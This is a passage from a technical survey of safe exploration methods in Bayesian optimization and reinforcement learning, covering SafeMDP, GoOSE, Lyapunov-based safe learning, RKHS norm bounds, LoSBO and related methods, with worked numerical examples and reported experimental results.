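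Wachi and colleagues prove that the value their method computes converges to a blend of the optimistic and pessimistic values, but this does not prove that the rover finds the best safe route. If no safe measurement can determine whether a state is safe, the optimistic and pessimistic plans may differ indefinitely, and a rover following this rule could linger near that state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) instead presents SNO-MDP, an algorithm that first explores to certify states as safe and then optimises the reward within the certified region, much as StageOpt does for settings. The paper claims that the resulting reward is near-optimal.

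Berkenkamp's thesis lists this difficulty, "unlearnable, yet desirable decisions", among the challenges for task-driven exploration. It also lists the opposite case, decisions that are safe and informative but undesirable. Square E in the grid is an example of the first kind if F is unsafe and E holds a large reward. An example of the second is a measurement that earns nothing itself but would open up a rewarding region. A planner that optimizes only reward will never take that measurement.

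GoOSE, the add-on to unsafe optimizers described in the previous section, addresses both. In an MDP, it applies the return requirement to both its safe set and its optimistic set. A destination like E, which has no safe way back, therefore eventually drops out of the optimistic set. Until then, GoOSE takes measurements that help determine whether a safe way back exists, even if they earn no reward.

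To find a path to a fixed destination, GoOSE ranks uncertified states by the path cost of reaching them through certified states plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. It multiplies that estimate by a factor above 1, which favours states closer to the goal. GoOSE also expands its safe set faster than SafeMDP. If each state in a row of m states has a lower limit that certifies the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to certify them all, because it extends its reach by only one step per round. GoOSE needs one round because it repeats the expansion until nothing changes.

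Turchetta and colleagues tested it in 2019 on 64 route-finding problems at 16 places on Mars. The figures below are relative to SafeMDP:

| | GoOSE | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30% | 38% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 38% | 518% |

GoOSE has a modest lead when the aim is to limit the number of measurements. The method of Wachi and colleagues explores with about one eighteenth of the driving, which may well matter more for a rover, but it can't guarantee finding a path that exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could reduce this gap by giving lower priority to states far from the rover. They also fitted the kernel for each site to 1,000 noisy measurements taken beforehand at random locations, which on a real mission would have to come from satellite images.

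### When the effect of an action is unknown

All of these methods know where each action leads. For a walking robot or a car on ice, that is the very thing the learner has to find out. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the next state as

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ),

where u is the action, h is now an engineer's approximate model (not a threshold), and g is its unknown error. A GP models the error. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action for every state, and safety means that the system can always recover. The states from which a policy brings the system back to its goal, without leaving the set on the way, form the policy's region of attraction. For a car, recovery might mean returning to a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane.

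Checking recovery directly would require following every possible path to its end. With a Lyapunov function v, it is enough to check one step from each state. This function is smooth, zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step of the policy lowers v throughout the set of states with v(x) ≤ c, the system cannot leave that set and must eventually reach the goal, so the set is part of the region of attraction.

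The GP predicts the next state only up to an error, so the method bounds the next value of v:

v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v · β · σ(x, u),

where L_v limits how fast v can change. The policy passes at x if the upper end is below v(x). Nobody can check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and require a larger drop at each point:

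upper limit < v(x) − L_Δ · τ, with L_Δ = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the system and the policy. The margin L_Δ · τ accounts for any possible failure between grid points.

For example, let the state be one number between −1 and 1, with v(x) = x², xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ and the policy u = −0.5x, so that each step halves the state. Then L_v = 2, L_f = 1, L_π = 0.5 and L_Δ = 5. At x = 0.6, v is 0.36. If the GP predicts 0.3 for the next state with β · σ = 0.05, the upper limit on the next value of v is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, a guaranteed drop of 0.17. With τ = 0.02, the check requires a drop of more than 0.10, so x = 0.6 passes. With τ = 0.05, it requires a drop of more than 0.25, so x = 0.6 fails, even though the policy drives the state to zero.

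The check fails near the goal on any fixed grid. At x = 0.1, v is only 0.01, so it cannot drop by 0.10. With the same uncertainty everywhere and τ = 0.02, only states more than about 0.52 from the goal pass. The user must therefore supply an initial policy already known to stabilise the system in a small region around the goal, and the algorithm assumes that v decreases there. A finer grid and more data shrink the region this policy must cover. With τ = 0.002 and β · σ = 0.005, states more than 0.16 from the goal pass.

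Once the method has certified a region, it can try actions the policy would not choose. An action is allowed if the upper limit on v at the next state is at most c, so that the system stays in the region and the policy can bring it back. Suppose the method has certified the whole range in the example, so c = 1. At x = 0.6, the action u = 0.2 pushes the state away from the goal, to a predicted 0.8. With β · σ = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84, which is below 1, so the action is allowed. The method picks the allowed action whose outcome is most uncertain, updates the GP, improves the policy and computes a new region.

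A poorly chosen Lyapunov function v can shrink the certified region but does not make it unsafe, because the check fails wherever v does not decrease. A Lipschitz constant or multiplier that is too small can make the region unsafe, because the check may then pass where it should fail.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that, with an additional bound on the RKHS norm of g, the learner explores as far as an ideal learner that knows v at the next state to within ε. The proof applies to an algorithm that finds the best possible policy in every round, which no computer can do in general. The practical version improves a neural network step by step and keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. If an update shrinks the region, the learner can return to the previous policy.

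They tested this version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it once it tips past a certain angle. The engineer's model had too small a mass and no friction, so the policy designed for it worked only close to upright. The new policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell, and the policy controlled it much better than at the start.

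The result shows that the parts work together on a system with two state variables. The formal guarantee did not cover the run because Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, which they say gives high probability for each state separately, not for all states jointly. The method is also limited to systems with few state variables because, like GoSafe, it uses a grid over the states. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest making the grid finer only where necessary.

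### Planning several steps ahead

The thesis also contains a version based on model predictive control, in which the computer plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and plans again. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) describes how this version tracks uncertainty. The current state lies in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. The method computes a new ellipsoid containing every state the system could reach with the next action, allowing for the GP's error and the error of treating the engineer's model as linear, and then repeats the calculation from there. Errors accumulate because each prediction starts from an uncertain state. If each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by 1.2 and adds 0.1, the ellipsoid's half-width grows from 0.1 after one step to 0.74 after five. According to *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration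 and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the safety guarantee holds only if all the ellipsoids stay inside the allowed region and the plan ends in a set of states known to be safe, so that a way back always exists. The method needs no grid over the states, but long plans soon become too uncertain to certify, so the system can explore only as far from the known safe set as a short plan allows.

### What each method takes as given

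Each step towards a more realistic problem requires something new from the user, in addition to the seed set and regularity assumptions of SafeOpt.

| Method | Effect of actions | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Known, no randomness | Seed states connected by safe routes |
| Wachi and colleagues | Known, no randomness | A GP model of the reward |
| GoOSE in an MDP | Known, no randomness | Connected seeds; a destination or a planner that proposes one |
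| Lyapunov method | Unknown, no randomness | An approximate model, a Lyapunov function, a stabilising initial policy, Lipschitz constants for system and policy |
| Predictive control | Unknown | An approximate model; a safe set in which every plan can end |

The hardest of these to supply is usually the Lyapunov function. For mechanical systems, the energy is often a good candidate. In the pendulum test, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's expected future cost, which falls with every step if every state away from the goal has a positive cost. The backup policy is usually easier to supply, because an approximate model is often accurate near the goal even when it is poor elsewhere.

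The assumption that actions have no random effects is more restrictive. Moldovan and Abbeel had allowed random transitions, but later work excluded them to get faster computation and a proof of full exploration. The theory of SafeMDP and that of the Lyapunov method therefore do not cover a gust of wind that is independent of the state. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), which cites both SafeMDP and GoOSE, again allows random transitions.

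## The norm bound: what it demands and what can replace it

Every frequentist multiplier described so far contains B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. The user has to supply B before the first trial.

### Calculating the norm

Many functions pass through any given pair of values. The one with the smallest norm is a sum of kernel bumps centred on the two inputs. Take the values +1 and −1 and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, and write k for the kernel value between the inputs. By symmetry, the bumps have weights a and −a. The function must equal 1 at the first input, so a − ak = 1 and a = 1/(1 − k). The squared norm is 2a² − 2a²k = 2/(1 − k), which gives

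smallest norm = √(2/(1 − k)).

If both values are +1, the same steps give √(2/(1 + k)). The distances in the table are for the squared exponential kernel.

| Kernel value k | Distance in lengthscales | Smallest norm, +1 and −1 | Smallest norm, +1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 14.1 | 1.00 |

A sharp drop in the function therefore requires a large norm, and at short distances, halving the width of the drop doubles the norm required. Neighbouring points on the drone's grid were about 0.14 lengthscales apart, so under this kernel a score that fell from +1 to −1 between two neighbours would have a norm of at least 14.

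The norm also limits height. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization*, a 2026 paper, derives the inequality |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √k(x, x), where ‖f‖ is the norm, so a function that reaches 5 has a norm of at least 5 when k(x, x) = 1. The same argument applied to a difference gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

If f has a norm of 2 and the kernel value between two inputs is 0.9, f can change by at most 0.89 between them. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality in place of a separate Lipschitz constant. For the squared exponential kernel, the inequality implies that the slope never exceeds the norm bound B divided by the lengthscale.

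A limit on the slope does not imply a limit on the norm, however. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list exact norms of several functions on the range from −1 to 1 under three Matérn kernels:

| Function | Roughest kernel | Middle kernel | Smoothest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 1.53 | infinite | infinite |
| sin(2πx) | 4.50 | 21.2 | 64.7 |

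The slope of |x| is never steeper than 1, but the kink at zero makes its norm infinite under the two smoother kernels. The sine wave has a finite norm under all three kernels, but the largest norm is 14 times the smallest. A value of B is therefore meaningful only for a particular kernel, and an engineer who changes the kernel has to find a new B.

### Having a finite norm and knowing a limit on it

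If the kernel is universal, as the squared exponential kernel is, every function on a finite set of candidates has a finite norm. The matrix K of kernel values is then invertible, and a function with values y has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y. SafeOpt's assumption that f belongs to the RKHS is therefore always true on its grid, but this helps the user little because the norm can be very large. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that drops from +1 to −1 between neighbouring points has a norm of at least 14 when the points are 0.14 lengthscales apart, and at least 141 when they are 0.014 apart.

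On a continuous range, requiring f to belong to the RKHS is a real restriction. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold*, also from 2026, points out that every RKHS excludes some continuous functions. Tokmak and colleagues consider the restriction mild because a universal kernel's RKHS contains a function within any chosen distance of f. But if f itself lies outside the space, the norms of these approximations grow without limit as they get closer to f, so the approximation argument gives no usable B.

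Data cannot give an upper limit on the norm of f either. For exact readings, yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smoothest function that fits them, and the norm of f is at least as large as that function's. If the two readings in the running example, 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, were exact, the norm of f would be at least 1.01. It could also be 100, because f could have a sharp spike at any unmeasured input. With noisy readings, even the lower limit is unreliable. Suppose f is zero everywhere and noise produces readings of +0.1 and −0.1 at two inputs with kernel value 0.99. The smoothest function through those readings has norm 1.4, although f has norm 0.

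### Why engineering knowledge does not yield a number

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a value of B. Some work for any kernel and define the norm through optimization problems over finite sets of inputs. These require exact values of f, and computing them generally gives only lower bounds on the norm. Others express f as a weighted sum of basis functions, so the norm depends on the weights, which users rarely know anything about.

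The norm is easiest to understand in terms of frequencies. For kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, the squared norm adds up the strength of f at each frequency, giving higher frequencies more weight. Rough functions therefore have large norms. For the squared exponential kernel, the weights grow extremely fast. With a lengthscale of 1, a component at frequency ω is weighted exp(ω²/2) times as heavily as an equally strong one at frequency zero. This factor is 7.4 at ω = 2 and about 66 million at ω = 6. An engineer may know that a machine responds weakly to fast variations, but to calculate B she would have to know how weakly, to a precision that no measurement offers.

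Most theory that uses the RKHS norm does not require a known bound on it. Proofs of how fast a kernel method learns need only assume that f belongs to the space, and the learning algorithm itself does not use the norm. SafeOpt, however, uses the bound B to decide whether a trial may go ahead. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a short sequel for control engineers, conclude that nobody can currently use established engineering knowledge to bound the norm reliably. Later work still assumes the norm is known. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes SafeOpt's requirements on the noise but keeps this assumption.

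A user might respond by choosing a very large B, but then SafeOpt can certify fewer inputs as safe. Consider the version without a Lipschitz constant, and suppose that h = 0 and a noise-free reading shows that the seed scores exactly 1. At a neighbour with kernel value k, the GP mean is k and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²), so the neighbour counts as safe if k ≥ B√(1 − k²). For the squared exponential kernel, this rule certifies inputs up to 0.47 lengthscales away with B = 2, but only up to 0.10 with B = 10. On a grid with points 0.14 lengthscales apart, it certifies no neighbours if B is above about 7. Further readings at the seed cannot help, since its value is already known exactly.

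With a Lipschitz constant, the search can still move beyond the seed, but it needs more readings because the confidence intervals are wider. Fiedler and colleagues add that it isn't clear what a "very conservative" value for the norm bound would be. A user with no sense of the scale cannot tell whether a bound of 10 is large enough to be safe.

### What happens when the norm is wrong

To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the range from 0 to 1, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.14. They first tested the usual two-standard-deviation interval without running a search. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the interval contained the whole function. It failed in 2,727 data sets per function on average, with a standard deviation of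 3,882 between functions. The largest possible standard deviation for counts between 0 and 10,000 with that average is about 4,450, so the interval must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. A Bayesian guarantee that averages over functions can miss the functions for which the interval almost always fails.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times per function. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value and the Lipschitz constant to 1.1 times the steepest slope, so that only the multiplier could be wrong. One version used a constant multiplier of 2. The others used the determinant form of the multiplier with different values of B and a stated failure probability of 1 percent. Fiedler and colleagues use the name Real-β-SafeOpt for SafeOpt with this computable multiplier. They claim no new mathematics for it, but they know of no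 earlier implementation with a valid multiplier.

| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

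Final performance is the recommended setting's margin above the threshold, as a share of the best possible margin.

Fiedler and colleagues emphasize results from a single function, which they selected because it produced many violations. Of 10,000 runs on that function, 2,862 were unsafe with the constant multiplier, 1,338 with the norm set to 2.5, and none with the correct norm. They defend the selection because the guarantee has to hold for every function the assumptions allow, so one clear counterexample refutes it. This is a fair reply, but 28.62 percent is not what a user should expect on a typical problem, since the average over the 100 functions was 3.95 percent.

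In the row for B = 2.5, the average failure rate of 0.86 percent is below the stated 1 percent, but the rate on the worst function is 13 times the stated one. A user who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the method had met its guarantee. The worst function failed this often even though the multiplier was well above 2. When the assumed noise variance matches the real one, as in this experiment, the multiplier is at least 2.5 + √(2 log 100) ≈ 5.5.

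Setting B to the correct norm kept the runs safe, but nearly a third of them never started exploring. At twice the correct norm, more than two thirds never started. A bound four times too low led to frequent violations on the worst function, so a user who guesses B has little room for error.

### The constants used in practice

Fiedler and colleagues list the constants that published work has used in place of a valid multiplier. The constant is 2 in Berkenkamp and colleagues' robot experiments, 2 in SafeMDP (effectively about 1.4), 3 in GoSafe and in a 2019 tracking controller by Helwa and colleagues, and 4 in GoSafeOpt.

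The defence of using constants is that they worked. The drone made 30 flights, all of them safe, and later methods succeeded on pendulums and robot arms. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can be a useful heuristic.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that the failure rate is as low as 1 percent, though. An experimenter would need about 300 complete runs without a violation to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 percent, and each robot experiment includes only a handful. In the simulations above, the constant 2 kept about 96 percent of runs safe on average. A handful of runs on real robots would probably all succeed even if the constant fails 4 percent of the time.

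How the experimenter chose the constant also matters. If she crashed a few drones while finding a value that works, the method as a whole was not safe, because the problem SafeOpt addresses allows no tuning phase. If she took the value from earlier papers, she is relying on her machine resembling the ones used there. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as people use them, produce cautious behaviour but do not enforce a hard safety constraint. Cautious behaviour may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional fall.

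### Certifying safety without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions that a practitioner can interpret and judge. Their own proposal, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the GP from the safety decision. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After each reading, the safe set becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ together with every x such that yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h.

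For example, with h = 0, L = 5 and E = 0.1, a reading of 1.0 certifies every input within 0.9/5 = 0.18.

The proof takes one line. The seeds are safe by assumption. If x enters the safe set after a reading at xₜ₋₁, then

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ₋₁) − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h.

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant L. The second holds because a reading can exceed the true score by at most E. Neither step involves probability, so if L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ.

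The rest of SafeOpt stays the same. The GP still determines the expanders, the potential maximizers and the next trial, but a bad GP can now only waste trials. The user can choose any kernel and multiplier and change them during the run. In the original SafeOpt, adjusting the multiplier to speed up a slow search would break the guarantee.

Fiedler and colleagues recommend setting E to twice the real noise limit. If E equals the limit, noise can push a safe setting's reading below h, and the operator may trigger an emergency stop in response to the apparent violation. With the doubled value, every newly certified setting has a true score far enough above h that noise cannot push a reading below h.

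On the same 100 functions, LoSBO with a multiplier of 2 had no unsafe trials. 0.018 percent of its runs never started, and its final performance was 90.9 percent, compared with 82.45 percent for SafeOpt with the correct norm. LoSBO also did better in tests with Matérn kernels and in tests where the GP's lengthscale was four times too long or five times too short. When the lengthscale was too long, Real-β-SafeOpt also made unsafe trials, although its norm bound was correct for the true kernel. LoSBO can do better with less information because it uses its confidence intervals only to choose where to measure, not to determine what is safe, so the intervals can be optimistic.

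These tests gave LoSBO an exact noise limit and a Lipschitz constant calculated from the function itself. SafeOpt had the same Lipschitz constant, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that a user could have found these numbers. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that both numbers are usually unknown and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. Fiedler and colleagues reply that an engineer can at least relate a slope to physical knowledge or a good simulation. This is an advantage over the norm, though it depends on the application.

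LoSBO also loses the guarantee that the search reaches the reachable optimum. SafeOpt's proof of this relies on narrow intervals to certify new inputs, but LoSBO doesn't use intervals to certify inputs. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1, the user sets E = 0.2, and an input z at the edge of the safe set has a true score of 0.3. With h = 0 and L = 5, certifying a neighbour 0.05 away requires a margin of 0.25. The highest possible reading at z is 0.4, and 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.25 is negative, so repeated readings at z will never certify the neighbour. SafeOpt with valid intervals would eventually certify it, since 0.3 − 0.25 is positive. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, but they report no such case in their experiments.

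The simpler safe set also makes it possible to search without a grid. Each reading y gives a ball of inputs certified as safe, centered on its input with radius (y − E − h)/L, and the safe set is the union of these balls and the seeds. LoS-GP-UCB, a second algorithm from the same paper, drops the expanders and potential maximizers, which were the reason for the grid. It uses gradient methods to search each ball for the highest value of the GP-UCB rule, then tries the best input it finds. These searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

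In one dimension, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions in two, six and ten dimensions, again calculating L from the functions, but compared it only with random search, a weak baseline. The tests show that the algorithm runs in ten dimensions, but they provide little evidence of how it would compare with LineBO or other methods built for high-dimensional problems.

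### Estimating the norm from data

Other methods keep the norm but try to estimate it during the search. Data alone give no upper limit on the norm, so each method has to add an assumption about the unmeasured part of f.

PACSBO first predicts the norm with a neural network trained on artificial functions whose norms are known. The network's inputs are the norm of the GP mean and a measure of how densely the search has sampled the domain. To check this initial estimate, the algorithm generates random functions in the RKHS that fit the readings up to noise and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. It requires B to be at least the average of their norms plus a statistical margin. If 1,000 random functions have an average norm of 6 and the norms can range from 2 to 12, the margin for 99 percent confidence is about 0.5, so B has to be at least about 6.5.

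The margin covers only the error from using 1,000 random functions instead of infinitely many. To apply the result to f, the method assumes that the norm of f is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. The user builds those functions from kernel bumps and chooses the interval their weights come from. A wider interval gives larger norms, so this choice has largely replaced the choice of B, and it is no easier to justify from engineering knowledge. Tokmak and colleagues leave a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to future work.

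Tokmak and colleagues supplied such a proof in 2025 for a successor with a different rule. The rule sorts the norms of the random functions and sets B to one near the top, or to the network's prediction if that is higher. For 99 percent confidence that B is high enough with probability 0.99, 662 random functions suffice, and B is the second-largest of their norms. With δ = 0.01 for the noise, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. B also replaces the Lipschitz constant here, so an underestimate makes the intervals too narrow and the certified steps too long.

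The assumption also changes, because the norm of f must now be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. But f is a single fixed function, and nothing about a drone makes its score resemble functions from a particular random generator. In 2026, Wenzel and colleagues, including Tokmak, placed both methods in a probabilistic setting where f is random, and considered a fixed f often more appropriate for control. These methods therefore move partway back from the frequentist reading of the guarantee to the Bayesian one.

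Both algorithms also use local norms. A function's norm on part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole domain, and f may be roughest in unsafe regions, where a system becomes unstable. A separate, smaller B near the data gives narrower intervals there. Tokmak and colleagues report successful tests on simulated robots and real pendulums, and better results than SafeOpt gave with a guessed norm. This suggests that estimating the norm is better than guessing it, but a few safe runs cannot establish that the estimates were high enough.

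### Estimating the norm from a dense grid

The approach of Wenzel and colleagues has a firmer mathematical basis but a more restricted use. It requires that f can be measured safely and without noise anywhere in the domain. The algorithm fits the smoothest possible function to readings on denser and denser grids and records its squared norm each time. These values rise towards the squared norm of f. For many kernels of limited smoothness, recent theory shows that the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing, provided f is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires. The algorithm therefore fits a power-law curve to the recorded values and uses its limit as the estimate of the squared norm. For example, if halving the spacing twice takes the squared norm from 20 to 22 and then to 23, the second increase is half the first. The fitted curve continues this halving, so its limit is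 24 and the estimated norm is about 4.9. A second algorithm estimates a bound on each future increase and adds these bounds to the current value to get an upper bound on the squared norm.

The estimates are very accurate. With up to 513 grid points, the two algorithms estimated the norm of sin(2πx) under the smoothest of the three Matérn kernels as 64.73 and 65.03, and the true value is 64.69. Wenzel and colleagues write that, for functions with known norms, the second algorithm always gave an upper limit on the norm. Their table has one exception, the same sine wave under the roughest kernel, where the estimate is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the algorithm gives an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. They acknowledge that the theory is exact only for infinitely dense grids and that the algorithms are partly heuristic on finite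 data. The algorithms would still miss a spike between grid points.

They also tested the first algorithm on a control rule for a chemical reactor, where a slow optimization program computes the right action for each state and the engineer wants a fast approximation. The program can be run on a computer for any state, so it is realistic to assume noise-free and safe evaluations. The estimated norm was 46. The resulting error limit for an approximation from 50 random points held at every point of a 100 × 100 check grid.

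SafeOpt has no such access in the problem it is meant to solve. The method for estimating B also needs a dense grid, which limits it to a few dimensions, and it doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel because the necessary theory doesn't exist yet. An engineer with an accurate simulator could estimate B in simulation and use that value on the real machine. The guarantee would depend on the real score being no rougher than the simulated one, so the simulator would have to reproduce any sharp drop in the real score.

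## The kernel, the Lipschitz constant, the noise and the safe starting point

The norm bound is the hardest input to supply, but SafeOpt also needs a kernel with a suitable lengthscale, a Lipschitz constant, a description of the noise and at least one safe setting to start from. It assumes that the system does not change during the run. Methods that avoid the norm bound rely more on some of these inputs. LoSBO, for example, bases safety entirely on the Lipschitz constant, a bound on the noise and the initial safe settings.

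### A lengthscale that is too long

If the lengthscale is too long, the standard deviation grows too slowly with distance from the data, and the GP is overconfident there. Experimenters usually choose the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP assigns to the readings. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that this method often fails when there are few readings, because short and long lengthscales can both explain them.

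Suppose an experimenter reads 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 0.5, with a noise variance of 0.01. With a squared exponential kernel, a multiplier of 2, a threshold of 0 and no Lipschitz constant, the result depends on the lengthscale as follows:

| Lengthscale | Likelihood relative to the first row | Lower limit at x = 1 | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.11 | x = 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.04 | x = 0.98 |
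| 2 | 3.0 | 0.37 | x = 1.42 |
| Infinite | 5.0 | 0.80 | everywhere |

The likelihood keeps rising with the lengthscale because the two readings differ by less than noise alone would typically produce, so a constant function fits them best. A program that maximises the likelihood would therefore certify every input as safe, and the next trial could be unsafe if the true score falls below zero at x = 1.2. Yet the likelihood is only five times as high at an infinite lengthscale as at 0.5. A safe search is especially prone to this error because its first trials lie close together near the seed, where the readings tend to be similar.

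Fitting the lengthscale during the run breaks the proof even when the fitted value is good, because the norm bound B holds for only one kernel. The gambler's argument behind the multiplier also averages over functions from a GP whose kernel must not depend on the noise. If the user picks the kernel after seeing the readings, the gambler is in effect betting with hindsight, and the expected fortune can exceed 1. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) report in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* that two earlier applications of SafeOpt-MC fitted the kernel this way and had safety violations.

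### Error bounds for an unknown lengthscale

Capone and colleagues replace the single lengthscale with a range. The user states a prior distribution over lengthscales, and the data turn it into a posterior. The method then picks a shortest value ℓ′ and a longest value ℓ″ that enclose the true one with probability 1 − δ. For any lengthscale in between, the standard deviation is at most γ times the one computed with ℓ′, where γ² is the ratio ℓ″/ℓ′, multiplied over all input dimensions. (This γ is not the information gain.) The full error bound multiplies the standard deviation for ℓ′ by

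γ · (β + 2‖y‖/σₙ),

where β is the largest multiplier needed for any lengthscale in the range, ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of readings and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. The second term allows for the different means that different lengthscales produce. If the original bound fails with probability ρ, the new one holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), or about 0.94 for δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01.

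In the example, with a range from 0.5 to 2, γ is 2. Even with β = 2, the factor is 2 × (2 + 26.9) ≈ 58. The interval at x = 0, where the experimenter has just measured, would be almost ±6, which is too wide to certify any point as safe. In five dimensions, with the same range for each, γ would be 32.

Capone and colleagues accept that the theoretical factor is impractical and use 2 in their experiments. Their method then reduces to taking the mean from the fitted lengthscale and the standard deviation from the shortest plausible one. With a fitted lengthscale of 2 and a shortest value of 0.5, the lower limit at x = 1 is 0.78 − 2 × 0.74 = −0.71, so the GP no longer certifies that input.

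This simple change helps a lot. On a data set of Boston house prices with 50 training points, 41 percent of test values fell outside the ordinary GP's interval and 19 percent outside the new one. On Sarcos, a data set with 21 inputs, 98 percent fell outside the ordinary interval and 8 percent outside the new one with 850 training points. Some of these misses reflect noise in the test values, but the rates are still too high for certifying trials. On the house prices, the new method's rate also rose from 19 to 35 percent when the number of training points increased from 50 to 450.

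The theory is also Bayesian, since it treats both f and its lengthscale as random. Capone and colleagues see no direct counterpart for a fixed f with a bounded norm, and regard this as an argument for the Bayesian view. A SafeOpt user therefore cannot simply replace the multiplier in the 2015 theorem with the robust bound. A 2019 method that gradually shortens the lengthscale during an ordinary search does not solve the problem either. It eventually finds the optimum, but it uses the longest lengthscales in its early rounds, when they are riskiest for a safe search.

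### Priors learned from related tasks

A manufacturer that has tuned many similar machines has better evidence for choosing a GP prior than two readings from a new one. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss and colleagues (2022) learn the prior from such earlier data. The learned prior could be confident about settings that the earlier data barely covered, so they build on F-PACOH, a method from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that pushes predictions towards high uncertainty where training data are scarce. They then search for priors that are safe enough to use, using measures of how reliable the uncertainty estimates are. They report that the method converged faster on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system while maintaining safety.

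The user now has to show that the new task resembles the old ones. Suppose a new machine and 19 earlier ones are a random sample from the same production line. The new one has a 5 percent chance of being the roughest of the 20, so even a prior that suits all 19 earlier machines may be too smooth for it. If the new machine has a different motor, this chance can't be calculated from the data. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that this kind of meta-learning has no formal safety guarantee.

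### Controlling the rate of violations

Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the constraint function, but in return they allow a fraction α of the trials to be unsafe. Their method adapts online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's uncertainty intervals according to how often they have been wrong.

For constraint readings without noise, the method keeps a running score v. After each trial it replaces v with

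v + η · (e − a),

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size and a is a target rate slightly different from α. The score sets the confidence multiplier for the next trial: v is the probability that a normal variable lies within that many standard deviations of its mean. A score of 0.95 therefore gives a multiplier of 1.96. Once v reaches 1 the multiplier is infinite, and only the seeds count as safe.

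In a run of 100 trials with α = 0.1, η = 0.5 and a starting score of 0.95, the formula for the target rate gives a ≈ 0.09, so each safe trial lowers v by 0.045 and each unsafe one raises it by 0.455. After ten safe trials, v is 0.50 and the multiplier has fallen to 0.68. An unsafe trial then brings the multiplier back to about 2. If the next trial is also unsafe, v rises to 1.41, and the method must spend ten trials at the seeds before exploring again.

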